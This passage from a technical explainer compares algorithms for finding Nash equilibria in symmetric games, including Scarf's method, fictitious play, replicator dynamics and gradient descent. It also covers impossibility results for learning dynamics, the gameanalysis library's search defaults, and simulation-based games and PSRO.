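The exclusion method in the last column is Berg and Sandholm's own complete method. It divides the space of strategies into boxes and calculates the regret at the middle of each. The rate at which regret can change between points is limited, so a high value rules out an equilibrium nearby. For example, if the regret is 0.3 and can change by at most 2 per unit of distance, there is no equilibrium within 0.15. The program discards each box that lies entirely within this distance of its midpoint and splits the others. At every stage, the remaining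 boxes contain all the exact equilibria, which none of the other four methods can guarantee. The exclusion method solved every game in this test, but its running time grows rapidly with the number of players and actions.

### Why simple rules of motion lack Scarf's guarantee

Scarf's method is complete, while fictitious play and replicator dynamics are not. Two theorems suggest that a more sophisticated rule of the same general kind would still be incomplete, though the theorems' assumptions differ.

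Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, call a rule uncoupled if each player's adjustment does not depend on the other players' payoffs. They prove that no uncoupled rule is guaranteed to converge to a Nash equilibrium, even in games with only one equilibrium. The theorem applies to smooth, deterministic rules in continuous time under which players react only to the current mixed strategies. Replicator dynamics with a separate strategy for each player is such a rule. Fictitious play also ignores the other players' payoffs, but the theorem does not cover it because it switches abruptly between best responses.

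This assumption limits what players can know, but a program with the whole payoff table can use everyone's payoffs. In a symmetric game, a player who knows their own payoff rule also knows everyone else's, because the rule is the same for all. The players could all run the same program and move towards the equilibrium it returns. The theorem explains why separate learners may fail to reach equilibrium, but it doesn't rule out a method that converges to a shared mixture.

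Randomness and memory also change the result. Hart and Mas-Colell, in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, showed that players who remember the last two rounds can almost surely reach an equilibrium in which nobody randomises, if the game has one. In one such rule, each player repeats their action if the last two rounds were identical and the action was a best response, and otherwise chooses at random. Once the players play such an equilibrium twice in a row, they stay there. From any other position, they eventually start choosing at random again, which gives them another chance to reach one.

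This rule is impractical for large games because the players are in effect guessing until they find an equilibrium, which can take extremely long. With ten players and three actions each, the chance of randomly drawing a particular equilibrium twice in a row is one in 3²⁰, or about one in 3.5 billion.

The theorem of Milionis and colleagues covers continuous, deterministic rules that depend only on the current strategies, including rules that use every player's payoffs. *Swim till You Sink* (2024) restates the result that, for some games, no such rule can both stay at every equilibrium and converge to the equilibria from every starting point.

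The precise version uses a broad definition of where a process can end up. A point is chain recurrent if the process can return to it with arbitrarily small errors. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) compares this to letting someone manipulate a computer's rounding errors. Resting points and cycles are both chain recurrent. Charles Conley proved that every such process converges to its chain recurrent points, so a rule succeeds if these points are exactly the Nash equilibria. The impossibility result holds in continuous and discrete time.

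The failure comes from the closed loop of equilibria in Milionis and colleagues' variant of rock-paper-scissors. If every path ended on that loop and the loop stayed in place, the rule would gradually squeeze the whole space of strategies onto it. No continuous rule can squeeze a space without a hole onto a loop, which has one. The loop lies in the four-dimensional space of pairs of strategies, so this example does not directly settle whether a convergent rule exists for a single shared mixture.

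Scarf's method avoids the problem because it only needs to find one point near the loop. Its walk also doesn't follow a continuous rule for moving a mixture, because the next step depends on the current cell and the face through which the walk entered it, and neighbouring grid points can have different labels.

The convergent rules that exist for nondegenerate games don't make equilibria faster to compute. Milionis and colleagues' algorithm for constructing these rules takes exponential time unless every problem in PPAD can be solved in polynomial time, and they conjecture that this is unavoidable.

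Some researchers instead treat the players' long-run behaviour as the solution of the game. *Swim till You Sink* studies sink equilibria, which are sets of action combinations that players can move between but never leave when one player at a time switches to a better action. Under replicator dynamics, every chain recurrent component contains at least one sink equilibrium. Such a solution may be a better prediction of what learners will do, but it doesn't help someone who wants a mixture with low regret.

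### The four methods side by side

The table compares the methods for a symmetric game with A actions. The last row uses the three games from Wiedenbeck and Brinkman's figures.

| | Scarf's method | fictitious play | replicator dynamics | gradient descent on G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| guarantee | an ε-equilibrium in every game | convergence in some classes, including zero-sum and potential games | in continuous time, if an interior path converges, its limit is an equilibrium | none in general |
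| work per step | deviation payoffs at one grid point | deviation payoffs at one mixture | deviation payoffs at one mixture | deviation payoffs and A² derivatives |
| more players | larger payoff table and a finer grid | larger payoff table | larger payoff table | larger payoff table |
| more actions | exponentially many cells; long walks possible | slower worst-case convergence | each run less likely to succeed | each run less likely to succeed; more derivatives |
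| typical failure | runs out of time | cycles or converges too slowly | circles, spirals outwards or misses unstable equilibria | stops at a false minimum |
| equilibria found | one per start | at most one per start; struggles with mixed equilibria | 5, 4 and 3 | 9, 2 and 10 |

More players are easier to handle than more actions, because adding players enlarges only the payoff table, while adding actions also raises the dimension of the simplex of mixtures to be searched. Wiedenbeck and Brinkman call complete methods "hopelessly slow" with many actions, and report that each run of a local search becomes much less likely to succeed.

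### A working order

Wiedenbeck and Brinkman recommend running both replicator dynamics and gradient descent from many starting mixtures, keeping the endpoints with low regret and merging the results. They typically use up to 100 starts. Replicator dynamics should start from interior mixtures, which give every action positive probability, because an action that starts at zero probability stays there.

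The value of restarting depends on why a run fails. If each run has a 5% chance of reaching some equilibrium, 100 runs will all fail only about 0.6% of the time. But 100 runs will miss an equilibrium that attracts just 1% of starts about 37% of the time, so the list of equilibria found can easily be incomplete. In rock-paper-scissors with w = 1/2, practically every start fails under replicator dynamics, so it helps to change the method rather than restart.

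By default, gameanalysis shifts the payoffs for replicator dynamics so that the lowest is slightly above zero. In rock-paper-scissors with w = 2, this gives a background payoff of c = 1.003. As we saw earlier, c must exceed 2 for the discrete update to converge, so runs that start close to the equilibrium spiral outwards. With this default, the equilibrium attracts nearby mixtures only if w is above about 31.6. The library still finds the equilibrium because its first starting point, which gives all actions equal probability, is the equilibrium. In a game with unequal stakes, the equilibrium would not be uniform, so the library would not find it this way.

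Several runs usually end at nearly the same mixture, so we also remove duplicates. Both this step and the regret filtering are automatic in gameanalysis, which treats two mixtures as the same if they are less than 0.001 apart. The cutoff needs some care, because a slow method may stop at slightly different points around a single equilibrium.

If the game has too many actions, we next restrict it to a few of them. We solve the smaller game, then calculate what the excluded actions would earn against the solution. If none would earn more than the average payoff, the solution is also an equilibrium of the full game. Otherwise we swap in some of the better actions and try again. Porter and colleagues' results suggest starting with small sets. Wiedenbeck and Brinkman's version stores the configurations only for the chosen actions, but keeps a row of payoffs for every action.

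With 50 players and 20 actions, the full game has about 7 × 10¹⁷ payoffs. If we restrict the players to three actions, a player's 49 opponents can divide among them in 1,275 ways, so 25,500 payoffs are enough to solve the restricted game and test all 20 actions. Trying all 1,140 sets of three actions would take about 29 million payoffs. This finds every kind of equilibrium with three or fewer actions, if we can solve the restricted games, but misses any equilibrium that needs more.

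Berg and Sandholm also recommend trying a fast method first and using their complete exclusion method if that fails, or running the two in parallel. The search function in gameanalysis can fall back on another complete method, Scarf's, but only if the faster methods have found nothing and the user has turned on the at_least_one option, which is off by default. With the option off, the function normally returns an empty list when the faster methods find nothing.

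The fallback starts from the endpoint with the lowest regret. According to the gameanalysis documentation, it uses Kuhn and MacKinnon's sandwich method. It begins with a grid of eighths and halves the grid step until the regret is at most 0.001, or another value the user chooses. According to the library's guide to the search functions, this may take exponential time, and selecting Scarf's method directly is "almost never recommended".

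*Finding a fixed point on the simplex* (Brinkman, 2017) gives an example where simplicial subdivision, the complete method, is useful. The game is a version of rock-paper-scissors in which every win adds 1 to a player's payoff, and the three losses subtract 2, 3 and 3. Its only symmetric equilibrium is (10, 13, 9)/32. Brinkman's test program starts with equal probabilities and applies the Nash map repeatedly, using two standard SciPy routines. Both fail, while simplicial subdivision finds the equilibrium. Fictitious play would cycle in this game because the product of the losses is larger than the product of the wins.

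Finding one equilibrium doesn't tell us whether there are others. The three-player example in *Computing equilibria in games with three or more players* has nine equilibria, although each player has only two actions. Gambit can search for more by running simplicial subdivision from random starting points. Showing that a list is complete requires a different kind of method, such as checking every support or excluding every region without an equilibrium.

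### Games known only through simulation

In many applications there is no payoff table, so analysts simulate the interaction, for example between traders in a market, and use the average results as payoffs. The simulation then often takes longer than the search for equilibria. To save time, analysts have often replaced a game with dozens or hundreds of players by one with very few, hoping that the smaller game's equilibria would also be approximate equilibria of the larger one. With Wiedenbeck and Brinkman's storage method, they can keep all the players as long as they have enough computing time to simulate the necessary combinations of actions.

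Restricting the set of actions is especially useful here. In the example with 50 players, there are 1,326 combinations in which everyone uses one of three chosen actions. Testing whether a single player would gain by switching to one of the other 17 actions requires another 21,675. The analyst can simulate just these 23,001 combinations instead of all those that 20 actions allow. The payoffs are still estimates, so a low measured regret is reliable only if the simulation errors are small compared with ε.

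Many simulated games are only partly symmetric. A market may have ten buyers and ten sellers, with incentives that are the same within each group but differ between the groups. The program then searches for one mixture for the buyers and another for the sellers. A buyer faces nine buyers and ten sellers, while a seller faces ten buyers and nine sellers, so the program needs a separate list of opponents' choices for each role. The search methods that need little computation work as before.

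If the players are learning programs, the list of possible strategies may be too long to write down. Policy space response oracles (PSRO), which Li and colleagues describe as a generalisation of the older double oracle method, builds the list as it goes. It starts with a few strategies, estimates their payoffs against each other and finds an equilibrium of this small game. It then uses reinforcement learning to train a new strategy that does well against the equilibrium, adds it to the list and repeats. Li and colleagues credit methods of this kind with state-of-the-art results in the video game StarCraft II and the board game Stratego.

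If PSRO starts with only rock in rock-paper-scissors with w = 1/2 and a shared mixture, it first adds paper, the best response to rock. In the game with rock and paper, everyone plays paper, so it adds scissors next. The list now contains the whole game, which still has to be solved. PSRO can use any equilibrium solver for this step, and fictitious play is a common choice. Here fictitious play would end up on the Shapley triangle with a regret of at least 1/7, while Scarf's method or gradient descent would find the equilibrium at the centre. In a larger game, an error like this would lead PSRO to train the next strategy against the wrong mixture.
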